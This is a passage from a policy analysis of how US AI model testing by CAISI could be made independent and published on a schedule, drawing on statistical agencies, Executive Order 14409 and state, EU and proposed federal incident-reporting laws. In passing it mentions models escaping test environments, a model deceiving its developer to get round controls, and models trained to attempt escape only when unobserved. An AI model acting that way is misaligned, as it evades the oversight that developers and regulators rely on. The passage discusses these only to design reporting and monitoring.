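| Chair of the UK Statistics Authority | The Crown, on ministers' advice, after a parliamentary hearing | Up to 5 years | The Crown, on listed grounds |

The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost. In July 2025 it estimated that Trump's main tax and spending law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Republicans controlled both chambers and could have removed the office's director. They attacked its methods but kept him. They may have expected to want a credible office when Democrats were next in power.

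A testing centre under Congress would have this independence but could not regulate AI companies. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. A centre that only tests would not need that power, but it would have more difficulty getting the classified information about cyberattacks and biological weapons that executive agencies control. Congress could also still close the centre by withholding money, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

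The Government Accountability Office already has a legal right to see federal agencies' records, so Congress would not need to create a new body to check what CAISI publishes. If Congress asked, the office's auditors could compare CAISI's published assessments with the unpublished ones and report whether the published ones were a fair sample, without revealing how any model carries out an attack.

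The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 moved Britain's statistics away from ministers by creating the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the Office for National Statistics and reports to Parliament. Most of the Authority's board members come from outside the civil service, and its regulatory arm checks official statistics across government against a published code. The Authority also criticises politicians by name. In 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, wrote to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, accusing him of a "clear misuse of official statistics" over the cost of European Union membership. Johnson objected to the letter but had no power to dismiss Norgrove. The Act doesn't cover the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department.

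### Could the rules for statistical agencies cover AI testing?

Federal statistical agencies have their own legal protections. A 2018 law requires them to produce relevant and timely information, be accurate and objective, and keep people's answers confidential. It also requires their parent departments to support them. Under the 2024 OMB rule that implements the law, known as the Trust Regulation, the agencies choose their own methods, hire on technical merit and decide what to publish and when. The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) counts 16 agencies and units that OMB recognises.

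CAISI probably cannot join the recognised statistical agencies as it stands. OMB can recognise only a body that works predominantly for "statistical purposes", which the law defines as describing groups "without identifying the individuals or organizations" in them. CAISI's most useful reports identify organizations, because they are meant to show what a particular developer's model, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, can do.

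A separate unit that counted AI incidents would fit much better. It could publish totals by type of harm, industry and severity without naming a company. Firms might also report more candidly, because the law bars the government from using this confidential data for regulation or law enforcement. The serious drawback is that if a developer told the unit that its model had escaped a test environment, the staff could count the event but could not give the developer's name to a regulator, so urgent warnings would need a separate channel.

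Congress could also copy the protections into CAISI's own law and leave out the ban on naming. Even then, the protections would depend on enforcement. The Trust Regulation, which took effect in December 2024, requires departments to let statistical agencies set up and manage their own advisory groups, but the administration disbanded the ten committees within months. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using some of their techniques for protecting people's privacy. Pierson and colleagues think this restriction conflicts with the agencies' authority to set their own methods.

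Inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, will review compliance at least every three years, starting on or after 10 December 2026. OMB's chief statistician is supposed to follow up on any failings they find. A career civil servant used to hold that post, but in 2025 the administration gave it to a political appointee who has another full-time job.

The regulation protects an agency from its department by giving most decisions to the agency's head. Its deeper weakness is that if the president replaces the head, those powers pass to the replacement. Matsumoto promised senators that career staff would approve any change to BLS data or methods and that the bureau would announce it in advance. A law for an AI testing centre could make that promise binding by giving a named career scientist the final decision on methods and findings.

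### The accountability objection

Experts insulated from politics make mistakes, and voters cannot remove them. Britain's Office for National Statistics measures unemployment with a household survey, and by 2023 only about 17% of the households it approached were taking part. The office suspended the figures that October, so the Bank of England had to set interest rates without a reliable unemployment rate. A review by Robert Devereux, a retired senior civil servant, found in June 2025 that the office's leaders had favoured new projects over core statistics and had been reluctant to hear bad news. The 2007 Act had protected them from ministers who might have insisted on fixing the survey sooner.

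AI testing leaves experts more room for error than measuring unemployment does. Economists broadly agree on what unemployment is, but testers have to decide which abilities are dangerous and how much help a model must give an attacker before it matters. Many of the people qualified to do this have worked for the companies they would be testing, or hold strong views about the risks of AI. If their mistakes led the government to restrict a safe model, that would harm the company and its customers. The majority in *Slaughter* applied a similar argument to regulators, holding that people who use public power must answer to someone the public elected.

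The usual reply is that elected officials should choose the questions and professional staff should decide the answers. Bowen and colleagues, among the strongest critics of the 2025 cuts, accept that an administration may stop collecting data on a subject if it respects the wishes of Congress and consults openly. Ministers can also deal with bad work without changing a number or dismissing someone for it. In Britain, the Cabinet Office and the Statistics Authority jointly commissioned and published the Devereux review. The government then split the top job in two, with one person to run the office and another to lead the statistical work.

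The Trump administration has done something similar with farm statistics. In early 2026 the Agriculture Department's final estimate of the 2025 corn harvest area differed so much from earlier estimates that the department began a review. Its statistics service planned to enlarge the sample for its June acreage survey by about 35% and to compare its early forecasts with the final results every year. BLS had a similar problem in August 2025, when its surveys were also losing respondents. Its large revisions were a fair reason to ask whether it needed bigger samples or better methods, but dismissing McEntarfer did not provide either.

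Still, officials who choose what to test can sometimes determine what the reports say. If they told CAISI to test only Chinese models, its reports would leave out bad news about American models even if nobody interfered with the scores. The division of labour works only if officials make their choices before anyone knows the results. A Commerce Secretary could publish a yearly list of the kinds of models and abilities the centre must test, and be allowed to drop an item only in writing and before testing on it began. Staff would have to be free to add models during the year, because developers release them too often for a yearly list to keep up. An official who expected an embarrassing result could still drop the subject in advance, but Congress and the press would see the decision and could ask for the reason.

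## Who decides whether results are published

Even if officials choose the subjects in advance, someone still has to decide whether to publish the results. The US government fixes the release dates for its main economic statistics up to a year ahead, so nobody makes that decision report by report. With AI evaluations, officials can decide each time, as they did when they told CAISI to stop publishing in June 2026.

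### The release calendar for economic statistics

OMB sets the rules for federal statistics in its Statistical Policy Directives. Directive No. 3, from 1985, covers about three dozen "principal federal economic indicators", including employment, inflation and national output. OMB publishes each year's release dates before the year begins. Agencies aim to release each figure within 22 working days of the end of the period it describes, and must announce and explain any change of date.

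The directive also limits who can see the figures early. When BLS finishes the monthly jobs report, it sends a copy to the president through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, normally on the afternoon before release. Anyone else who gets the figures under embargo can see them no more than 30 minutes before release. BLS publishes the report at 8:30 a.m. For the next hour, under the directive's original wording, the bureau's technical staff may explain the figures, but other executive branch employees may not comment on them.

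The delay keeps the figures separate from the government's view of them. In early 1971 a BLS official gave reporters a cautious account of a fall in unemployment that the Labor Secretary had welcomed, and the department soon ended the bureau's monthly press briefings. Congress's Joint Economic Committee responded by calling BLS witnesses to public hearings on the figures. Directive No. 4, from 2008, sets similar rules for most other federal statistics. Agencies must publish a yearly schedule and describe results in neutral terms, while policy officials put their opinions in separate statements.

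People with early access can still reveal something about the results before publication. On 1 June 2018, 69 minutes before a strong jobs report came out, Trump wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to seeing the numbers. He gave no figures, but bond yields and the dollar rose within minutes because traders guessed that the news was good.

A calendar also lets the public see when a report is missing. Without one, outsiders often cannot tell whether a report was suppressed or never written. During the shutdown of autumn 2025, BLS missed its 3 October date for the September jobs report, which it published on 20 November. Anyone following the economy knew on 3 October that the report was missing, and why.

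Suppose an AI testing centre has to report on 100 models by set dates. Officials suppress 20 alarming reports, and four of the other 80 are late for innocent reasons. A reader who finds a report missing can be 83% sure that officials suppressed it (20 out of 24). Now suppose there are no set dates, and the centre never tested another 100 models that came out. The reader can't tell which models were tested, so 124 models have no report, and the probability that officials suppressed any given one falls to 16% (20 out of 124). Officials who know this have much less to lose by withholding a result when no date applies.

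### The CDC's missed Thursdays

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes new findings on outbreaks in its *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. The report comes out on Thursdays by custom, and Directive No. 3 does not protect that schedule. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, the acting health secretary told health agencies to hold most public communications until a presidential appointee had reviewed them. The CDC then did not publish the issues due on 23 and 30 January, apparently the first gap in more than 60 years.

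The report resumed publication on 6 February, but without the bird flu findings that journalists had expected in January. One study, published on 13 February, found antibodies to the virus in three of 150 cattle vets, which suggested that doctors were missing some human infections.

The custom of publishing weekly partly served as a release calendar, because the first missed Thursday made the news. But no rule required officials to set a new date or explain why particular studies were delayed, so readers could not tell whether the bird flu findings were late because of what they showed.

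### The Pentagon's weapons reports

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions before mass production. It published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. According to POGO, a watchdog group, on 30 July the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports.

Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story, says that the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal of the unclassified reports and moved them to a network that requires a military access card. The Pentagon was concerned that other countries could use AI to find weaknesses in American weapons, presumably by combining details that look harmless on their own.

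Federal law seems to forbid this. As POGO explains, one statute requires the office to give Congress an unclassified annual report that needs no limits on distribution, and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. The office removed its weapons reports despite these requirements, whereas when the National Climate Assessment went offline in 2025, the government could argue that no law required it to host the document.

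The removal probably did little for security. On 17 August anyone who knew a report's address could still open it on the same website, and foreign intelligence services had already had years to download the older ones. POGO also posted its own copies. The Pentagon could protect future reports by keeping them off the internet altogether, but that would prevent the public scrutiny for which Congress wanted an unclassified version.

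Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation. Their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) also cites a Government Accountability Office audit, which found that a reorganisation had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee 173 weapons programmes. The public therefore lost easy access to the reports when it had more reason to check how much testing the office was still doing.

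### Executive Order 14409

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 made secrecy the default for testing the cyber abilities of American AI models. Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury and two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, 60 days to set up a testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, and CISA defends civilian networks. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, had only a consulting role.

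The testing process is a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also have to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term any other way, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The threshold is secret too, so the public doesn't know what the test contains or what score makes a model covered.

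Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first. A critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that a leaked earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order also states that the section does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

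The order leaves the NSA director's powers unclear. It tells the agencies to set the threshold and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", then gives the director "such a determination", which could refer to more than one decision. Senator Budd took it to mean the decision to share assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean the decision about which models are covered, which would let the director both set the standard and judge models against it. The second reading fits the wording better, because Section 3 uses "determine" for setting the threshold and for deciding whether a model is covered, but not for sharing assessments. Under either reading, the director's agency helps build a test whose results outsiders cannot check.

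The NSA has a third interest, because it uses software flaws to spy. It exploited a flaw in Windows for years before it told Microsoft. In 2017, hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and other attackers used it in WannaCry, an outbreak of malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. An agency that could use a hacking ability itself may be slow to warn the public that AI models have it.

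### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework on time, at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish the text and would show it only to selected companies. Officials also withheld the testing metrics and when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

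Sources told Axios that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If they are right, the framework leaves out open models and covers the ones that outsiders are least able to examine.

The secrecy matters more because the framework has significant consequences. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies had seen the Commerce Department impose export controls on Anthropic's models in June. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a wider release. Anthropic's treatment may not have caused OpenAI's decision, but a company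 in OpenAI's position would find it hard to refuse such a request.

Groups on both the left and the right pressed for publication. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported in September that more than two dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, had signed a letter asking for the framework's text. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and another group led the letter. The signatories warned of a loss of public trust and argued that public debate would help the government keep its lead over China. They also feared that secrecy would entrench the largest companies, because officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

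Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes another attempt. The group requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. In a letter dated 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of those records. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, which the government withheld partly because disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". In another 28 records, mostly emails, officials told AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The first dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were apparently clearing partners before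 they had settled the rules.

The White House had not published the framework by early November, and nothing since suggests that it has. A judge could still order its release, but information requests are a poor substitute for scheduled publication. Protect Democracy received a refusal only after 84 days and a lawsuit. Even simple requests to the Education Department took an average of 171 days in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

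### The security case for secrecy

An evaluation of a dangerous ability can serve as a guide to using it. If a report describes which attacks a model completed and how testers got past its safeguards, attackers don't have to work this out themselves. Even a score alone shows attackers which model is worth their effort. Defenders may need months to patch every vulnerable system, and an attacker can exploit any system they miss.

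Publishing the details of a test also makes it less reliable. Developers can train models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and scores then rise without a matching rise in ability. If a company knew the exact threshold for a covered model, it could tune a model to score just below it and avoid the government's review.

The Pentagon's argument about AI gives officials another reason to withhold information. An official checking a report for dangerous details normally asks what a reader could do with that report alone. If AI can easily combine it with thousands of others, the official has to predict what every future combination might reveal. Nobody can do that reliably, so withholding more than seems necessary is a reasonable precaution.

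Confidentiality can also improve testing. Companies may be more willing to hand over unreleased models and customer names if they trust officials to keep both private. Publication is also irreversible, while a government that withholds a result can still release it later. If wrongly publishing a result would help attackers shut down a power grid, and wrongly withholding it would delay researchers by a few months, officials should err on the side of withholding it.

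### What publication adds

These arguments are strong for test questions, working attacks and ways to defeat safeguards. They are weaker for summary scores, such as those in the July report on Kimi K3, which contained nothing attackers could copy. They are weakest for the rules of the process. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

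Secrecy also keeps information from the people who defend computer systems. Executive Order 14409 promises help to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which rarely employ anyone with a security clearance. The critic on LessWrong pointed out that most staff at AI companies lack one too. Attackers can try a model once it is public, so keeping its score secret after release may withhold more from defenders than from attackers.

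Classification also doesn't guarantee that a result stays secret. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering model details and threat data in federal systems creates a target for attackers. Even a specialist agency can fail to protect its secrets, as the NSA did when it lost its Windows tool. Silence is also reversible only for a limited time. If a hospital needs a warning in October, publishing the result the following summer does not repair the damage.

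In his letter, Senator Ted Budd argues for publication on competitive grounds. He describes American AI companies as part of a wider research community in which outside groups build tests and look for weaknesses. More published work from CAISI, he argues, would help developers of both models and tests and improve the private sector's ability to monitor AI. He praises the NSA's expertise and does not want CAISI to replace it.

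The obvious objection to publication is that Chinese developers can read the reports too. The leading American companies also gain least from it, because CAISI can give them its findings in private. Budd's argument is strongest for smaller developers, university researchers and business customers, who have no such access. Whether their gains outweigh what Chinese companies learn depends on how much detail a report contains, which is another reason to publish scores and withhold methods.

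### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the benchmark should stay classified and tries to separate the NSA director's two roles. It proposes that federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts, assess the models. It suggests four centres, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Government agencies would make the final decision after seeing the laboratory's assessment.

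Such laboratories take no money from the developers they would assess, because their contracts restrict outside work. Using them would add time and expense, which the proposal describes as manageable. The proposal also calls for NIST to publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner, so that companies would at least know how to get early access.

An outside laboratory could catch a badly designed test or a scoring mistake that the NSA had missed. It would be less useful against political pressure, because all four laboratories depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The proposal also leaves the results classified, so officials could hide an accurate assessment just as easily after a laboratory had confirmed it.

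### A two-level report

One way to reconcile security with publication is to split each evaluation report into two parts. The main results would be published on a date set in advance, and details that could help an attacker would go in a classified annex. US intelligence agencies already do something similar with their yearly threat assessment, which has public and classified versions.

| Subject | Public report | Classified annex |
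|---|---|---|
| Models | Names, versions and dates of tests | Names of models not yet released |
| Cyber ability | Scores, margins of error and comparison with the last report | Test questions, transcripts and working attacks |
| Safeguards | Share of malicious requests that the model refused | Methods that defeated the safeguards |
| Threshold | Whether each model counts as covered | How staff calculate the threshold |
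| Withheld material | Number of items withheld and general reasons | The items themselves |

Suppose the law sets the release dates at 31 March and 30 September. The process could borrow most of its rules from economic statistics:

1. Thirty days before release, staff settle the scores and deposit a sealed copy with the Government Accountability Office.
2. The NSA then has ten days to identify details that belong in the annex. It gives written reasons but cannot change a score.
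3. Developers have the next ten days to correct factual errors.
4. The president receives the public report the afternoon before release.
5. Staff publish at 8:30 a.m., and other officials wait an hour before commenting.

For an exceptionally dangerous ability, even a score might reveal too much, so the public report could state only that a model had crossed the threshold. An unreleased model would count towards the published total of tests, and its results would appear in the first report after its release. Readers would then know how many results had yet to be published. They cannot learn this under the present arrangements, and H.R. 9363 would let the director decide whether to publish.

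The president might still have the legal power to stop a report, so the law could require a signed notice of postponement, with a reason and a new date, on the morning the report was due. This would end the kind of quiet instruction CAISI reportedly received, though it would not force publication.

The two-level report would make silence and selective publication harder to hide. Its main weakness is that readers could not check the headlines against the evidence. A score could be wrong, or officials could choose easy tests so that every model looked safe. The sealed copy would show whether anyone had changed a score late in the process, but only people with clearances could judge whether the score was right. The Federation's proposal would be more useful to the public if an FFRDC repeated a random sample of the tests and published a short statement on whether its results agreed.

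Officials could also put too much in the annex. Publishing a count of withheld items would reveal this but not prevent it. Officials could also take down a good report after publishing it, as the Pentagon did with its old reports.

The secret threshold would also be hard to protect. If a model that scores 60 is not covered and one that scores 70 is, everyone knows that the threshold lies between them, and each later report could narrow the range. Publishing scores in broad bands would slow this but would also hide small changes in ability. Staff could instead publish the threshold and keep changing the secret questions, making it harder for a company to aim just below it.

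Two reports a year would be too slow for an emergency. If staff found in April that a model already on sale could break into hospital networks, 30 September would be too long to wait, but an immediate public warning might reach attackers before hospitals could respond. Staff would need to warn the developer and the hospitals first, then decide when to tell everyone else. The date of the public warning could not be set in advance, but the next scheduled report could disclose when staff issued it and how long they waited.

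## Getting information from AI developers: voluntary agreements and legal duties

To publish on time, a testing centre needs information that mostly belongs to the companies it tests. No US federal law requires AI developers to let the government test their models, or to tell the government when a model escapes its limits. CAISI tests closed American models under voluntary agreements with five companies. California and the European Union legally require developers to report incidents, but the reports stay confidential.

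### What developers supply

Testers need access to the model itself, ideally before release and with its safeguards removed. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the test measures how well it refuses, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusal. A developer can cut off access openly by ending its agreement. It can also limit access without outsiders noticing, for example by handing over the model three days before launch or lending a weaker version than the one its own staff use.

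A monitor also needs developers' own safety reports, because the most capable models are often still used only inside the company that built them. A company can keep issuing these reports but disclose less by making them vaguer or blacking out more of the text.

Incident reports are the easiest to lose. Staff have to notice the event, decide that it fits a definition and tell someone outside the company. If lawyers advise them to keep quiet, the result looks the same as a month without incidents. Even complete reporting can mislead. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, points out that a developer can reduce escapes either by training a model not to try or by accidentally training it to try only when nobody is watching, and both produce fewer reports.

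### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The centre signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the May agreements let government staff test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities and let experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

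No law requires an AI developer to stay in a voluntary agreement. A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do, and courts rarely enforce one. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published the full terms of its agreements with developers, so outsiders can't tell how much notice either side must give before leaving.

Edwards reports that NIST said the May agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the government and the companies had renegotiated to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A later Secretary could renegotiate again and ask for less, for example by dropping testing before release, and companies would have little reason to object.

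For now, companies have reasons to cooperate. Government testers have information about weapons that private laboratories can't legally obtain. Companies may also fear government action after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June. Anthropic kept working with CAISI through that dispute and an earlier one with the Pentagon, which suggests that the arrangement is more durable than its legal basis alone would make it. But companies that cooperate partly out of fear may stop when the administration changes.

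In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, which could make it harder for companies to justify refusing evaluation. An easier improvement would be a clause in every agreement that requires either side to give 90 days' notice before leaving and lets CAISI make the notice public. A company could still leave, but testers would have time to finish their work and Congress would have time to ask why it was leaving.

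### Duties in California, New York, Illinois and Europe

California's SB 53 was the first American law to make frontier developers report safety incidents. It covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs reach. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but the law defines these narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury.

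Two other kinds of event count under SB 53. One is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The other is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The largest developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

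New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, closely follows California's definition but sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when a company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't wait for a full investigation before reporting.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 by the start of June 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, says its scope is similar to that of the other two state laws, with incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The bill mainly adds a requirement for independent audits. He says the states cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million. By July the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act counted SB 315 among the existing state laws that their bill would displace. Illinois bills passed before June take effect the following January unless legislators choose another date, so the duties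 probably begin in 2027.

The EU AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Providers of such models must report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, have a separate duty to report to national authorities.

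The EU AI Act doesn't say how many days developers of general-purpose models have to report a serious incident, so the accompanying Code of Practice does. A company that signs the Code has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did, but they still have to comply with the Act.

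| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers of frontier models | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
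| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | A yearly report by the office | No regular publication of incidents |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

These laws give officials much more information than they give the public. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, so a journalist who requests one will probably be refused. The American laws also don't give government testers a right to examine models, so CAISI would still depend on its voluntary agreements with developers even if every state passed a law like California's. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model for an evaluation.

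### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create the first federal duty to report AI incidents. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. It grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which they had released in June.

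The bill takes over most of California's definition but removes the two conditions about injury.

| Event | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them | Only if it results in death or injury | Always |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Always |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls | If it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same |
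| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Always | Always |

This is a large improvement for monitoring, because a warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it never lost control if its staff shut the model down within an hour. In its essay, the Canary Institute takes the term to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, and asks Congress to clarify the definition.

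The reports could also contain little information. They must give the date, explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary who runs the system may ask for more by regulation. The Canary essay is mostly right to criticize the bill for granting no power to investigate, but it overlooks a clause that would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment by an outside verifier after an incident at one of the largest developers. The developer would have to open its records and systems to that verifier.

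The most original part of the bill is its requirement for independent verifiers. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department. Roughly five companies meet those thresholds. The verifier would assess whether the company's safety practices were adequate and report at least every six months. The government and the company would receive the report at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. If this worked, the public would get regular findings on American models even if CAISI weren't allowed to publish.

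Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the idea because technical standards written into law would soon be out of date. He expects verifiers to do good work because they would compete on reputation and could lose their licences. However, each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, so verifiers could win business by being lenient as easily as by being rigorous. Companies that issued mortgage bonds before 2008 chose and paid their own credit rating agencies, and many of those bonds kept top ratings until shortly before they failed. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly review of the market by the Government Accountability Office to prevent such leniency, but it also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits.

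The system would depend on the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint with no Senate vote and no fixed term. The bill provides no appropriation for the work. An administration that disliked the system could weaken it without breaking the law. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work, so the duty would never begin if no verifier got a licence. The Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but cannot lower it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, some would drop out of the reporting system. King wants Congress to let the threshold move in both directions.

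State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies of the incident reports and verifiers' assessments. They could then sue a developer for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. This could help if the federal office is inactive, but states would opt in "pursuant to the regulations" of the Under Secretary, and the bill provides only that the Under Secretary *may* write regulations on how to opt in. A company could argue that no state can opt in until those regulations exist.

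The bill would produce little public information. From January 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress is about to end, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

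### One national rule or several

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. It isn't clear what "new" means. King describes the clause as applying to new state laws. According to the Canary essay, however, the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the bill would override. The word "enforce" supports the summary's reading, but a court would have to decide.

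The sponsors argue that companies need one standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, contrasts uniform rules with "a fifty-state patchwork". King adds that state rules could contradict one another and force companies to build different products for different states. This argument is stronger for product rules than for incident reports, because sending the same report to three offices takes very little extra work.

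A better argument for a single rule is that it would produce better data. Suppose California, New York and Illinois each publish an anonymised summary that lists four incidents. The total could be anywhere from four, if every incident was reported to all three states, to 12, if none was reported to more than one. Readers can't tell, because the summaries leave out the details needed to match reports. One federal office with one definition could give a single total. It could also compare the reports with classified information, and under the FRONTIER Act's wider definition it would receive warnings that California's law doesn't require.

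The main argument against relying on a single office to collect reports is that every report is lost if that office fails. Suppose each office has a 20% chance of being out of action in a given year because of a vacancy, a budget fight or an instruction from above. With three offices that fail independently, the chance of losing every report falls from 20% to 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Real offices are not fully independent, but governors in three states are much less likely to share a motive for silence than two officials who work for the same president.

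The FRONTIER Act would send the country's incident reports to the department that houses CAISI, so CAISI's experience in 2026 makes this a practical concern.

The July text also leaves a gap at the start, because preemption would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting channel. Until that channel was working, California might be unable to enforce its duty, and companies would have no way to report under the federal one. A permanent gap is also possible. The Canary essay warns that if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, perhaps for compelling companies to speak, the ban on state laws could survive because nothing in the bill ties the two together.

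The sponsors have already made some concessions. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing preemption in the June draft, King reports. That draft would have preempted state laws on AI development in general, but only for three years, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Preemption in the July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower scope and the auditing rules in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. However, a permanent ban on state reporting laws may be worse for continuous monitoring than a broader ban that expires.

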